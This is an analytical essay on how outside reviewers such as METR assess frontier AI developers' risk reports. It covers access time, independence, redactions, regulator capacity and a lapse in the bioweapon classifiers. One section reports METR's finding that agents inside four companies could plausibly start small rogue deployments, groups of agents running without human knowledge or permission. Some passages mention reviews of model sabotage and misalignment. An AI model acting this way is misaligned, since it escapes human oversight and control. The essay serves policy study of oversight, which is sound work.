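After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review, along with one that the company had already resolved in correspondence. METR published both versions of the review and listed what it had removed. Publishing only the final version would have hidden how much the reviewers' questions had improved the report.

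In May 2026 METR judged another report more harshly. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to its announcement, METR accepted that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed about the risk largely because of its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model could automate research.

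A short summary of an expert review should give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the evidence offered for it. A headline that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate for both reviews, but it would leave out METR's finding that one of the reports didn't support its own conclusion.

### Four developers at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored the models.

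METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to shut down. The assessment was not tied to a product launch, which matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

The companies could redact information about themselves from the public report, but they had no right to approve it. They could also leave at any time without an announcement, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked what METR found. METR acknowledged this weakness and said it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

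### How much time and access is enough?

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* to describe how much confidence an outside audit can justify. At level 1, auditors examine specific systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 require increasingly deep and continuous access. At level 4, verification is continuous, and auditors should be able to detect a company trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

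A hurried reader could judge from a single number how much to trust an approval. But the levels describe how auditors work, and nobody has measured what share of real flaws an audit at each level finds. An organisation could estimate this share by planting errors in the material that auditors receive.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific standards for testing the most capable models. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Its examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or recognised publications, experience of designing a widely used test for that risk, or three years of applied work in the field.

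Evaluators should also have suitable access, which may include access to the model's internal activity, information about its training, and a version with few safeguards. For most risks and methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as a sign that evaluators had enough time. Developers normally have to involve independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. They may rely on their own staff alone if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they have looked for qualified external evaluators and found none.

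In practice, reviews vary widely in length. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, half the Code's indicative minimum. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not assess the model's alignment or whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the full period would just meet the European Code's minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations. But 30 days is the maximum, so the government could get less time than the Code's minimum.

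| Review or standard | Time | Task |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4, 2025 | About 10 weeks | Check one risk report |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | 3 weeks | Check one risk report |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | 10 business days of model access | Test the model on five tasks |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks | Answer one question using internal data |
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Test a model for a serious risk |
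| US framework | Up to 30 days before release | Give the government early access |

The number of days is an incomplete measure of reviewing time. Over 20 days, two full-time reviewers have 320 working hours, while one half-time reviewer has 80. Reviewers may also lose much of that time waiting for answers or repairing software. To show that reviewers had enough time, a developer should publish the hours they worked and the date they got full access, along with the review's start and end dates.

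### Can public bodies use the results?

Expert reviews can inform regulators, but regulators also need their own experts. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office employed more than 125 people. Only some of them work on the safety of advanced models, since the office also has units for research, innovation and other policy. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff that year, but it relies on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

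These bodies probably have enough people to read what developers send them. If five developers each produced 12 documents of 200 pages a year, one person reading at four minutes a page could finish them all in 800 hours, about half a working year.

Checking the claims takes far more work. If METR's 1,100-hour study of Anthropic is a guide, examining one question at five developers twice a year would take 11,000 hours, or nearly seven full-time specialists. Covering five questions as thoroughly would take more than 30 specialists. A government could employ that many, but they would be a large part of either body's staff, and few people have the right expertise.

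Outside reviewers can reduce this load if a regulator can rely on their work. The regulator would still have to check some of their reviews and decide what to do when a reviewer finds a problem. A reviewer such as METR can publish a criticism, but it can't order a company to change anything.

### The platforms that nobody had listed

A mistake that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows how a serious problem can fall outside every review. The company uses *classifiers*, programs that scan conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they had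 around 133 million exchanges with the models.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) overlooked these platforms. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept, had people examine 62 that the search flagged, and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. This finding is reassuring, but the safeguard was missing for about eleven months.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims several times in this period, but on other subjects. Its October 2025 and March 2026 reviews were about sabotage by the model itself, and its review of the February report covered only the section on automated research. In the formula above, s was zero for this flaw, so more time or greater skill would not have helped.

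A wider review might have missed the gap too. Someone checking a report's claims will naturally examine the systems it describes, and this report did not describe the feedback platforms. To find the gap, a reviewer would need a list of every route by which people reach the model, from a separate source such as server records, to compare with the traffic the classifiers had scanned.

An assurance checklist could prompt the developer to do this with an item such as "every person outside the company who can use the model does so through the classifiers". Anthropic might have confirmed the item without checking, as it first did with training pressure, or the item might have led someone to check.

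Reviewers should also choose some of the sections they read. If the developer always chooses, it may pick the ones it has prepared most carefully, even without meaning to hide anything. Adding one randomly chosen section to each review would give the developer a reason to prepare every section carefully.

### Reviewers who need the company's goodwill

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need. They should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In October 2026 Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

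METR does not take payment from Anthropic for these assessments. It is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, though it accepts free use of companies' models for its research. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so its finances could withstand losing any one company's goodwill. But it needs access to do this kind of review, and the companies decide who gets it.

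Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would have to step aside if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

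The criticism of METR's authority is hard to dispute. METR said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The effect of social ties is harder to assess. They could make a reviewer reluctant to embarrass a friend, but could also help the reviewer learn whom to ask and what to ask about. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which shows that it is willing to disagree, but readers can't tell from this what it chose not to publish.

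The terms of METR's reviews have improved, but not steadily. Anthropic could veto the March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, while none of the four companies covered by METR's joint report could block it. Anthropic again had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced the new arrangements. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions.

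A veto affects what readers can learn even if the company never uses it. Readers can't tell whether reviewers softened a published review to avoid a veto, or whether a critical review exists that was never published. Announcing each review when it starts would partly solve this, because people would notice if it never came out. Anthropic let METR say publicly, while the work was under way, that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report.

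### Too few evaluators and more to steal

METR is hard to replace, whether a developer dislikes its terms or the public distrusts its verdict and wants a second opinion. In 2026 METR alone reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and helped to test both companies' internal monitoring. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

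Having one group assess several developers makes them easier to compare, but the group's blind spots then affect every assessment. A blind second review by another group would offer some protection.

Adding evaluators would also add places where secrets could leak. If each of ten organisations had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but called the incidents near-misses.

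METR restricts what each employee knows to limit the damage from a leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with code names for the most sensitive projects. This makes review harder, because a colleague who would recognise a problem may not have permission to hear about it. In the 2025 pilot, METR first limited the material to a small team and only later shared information about the report with the rest of its core staff.

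Testing can also put other people at risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that recent incidents involving its models took place in outside organisations' test environments. Anthropic then asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to safety practices. Giving evaluators a less restricted model helps them find out what it can do, but they need to contain it as securely as the developer would.

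### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

METR's autumn study of Anthropic had the deepest access of these reviews, but METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

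METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. With such a wide range, the estimate depends heavily on how the reviewers interpreted evidence that nobody else can see, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

Private access revealed an important difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the figure was higher. Both statements could be true, but the public one sounds much more certain. METR's *Review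 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A company that redacts a number could at least let the reviewer publish the range it falls in, or say whether knowing the number would make a reader more or less worried. For a claim about a threshold, the most useful fact is often how close the company is to that threshold, and the company can usually disclose this without revealing how it got there.

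Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks the science of keeping AI under human control is too immature for anyone to certify that a company is safe. Companies' claims are often too vague to verify, and experts disagree about what the evidence means. Published evidence would let competitors copy safety methods that work, help scientists outside the industry take part in setting standards, and show which evaluators are competent.

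Anthropic uses trusted evaluators because it can't safely publish everything. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary but disagrees about how much to withhold. The case for leaving the reading to experts is strong for details that would help someone build a weapon. It is weaker for trade secrets, because the company gains from keeping them private while the public bears part of the risk.

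As with the links in a layered summary, readers who never open the extra evidence still benefit when other specialists check it. Without that evidence, readers have to rely on the reviewer's reputation, which is hard to judge when so few people can check the reviewer's work.
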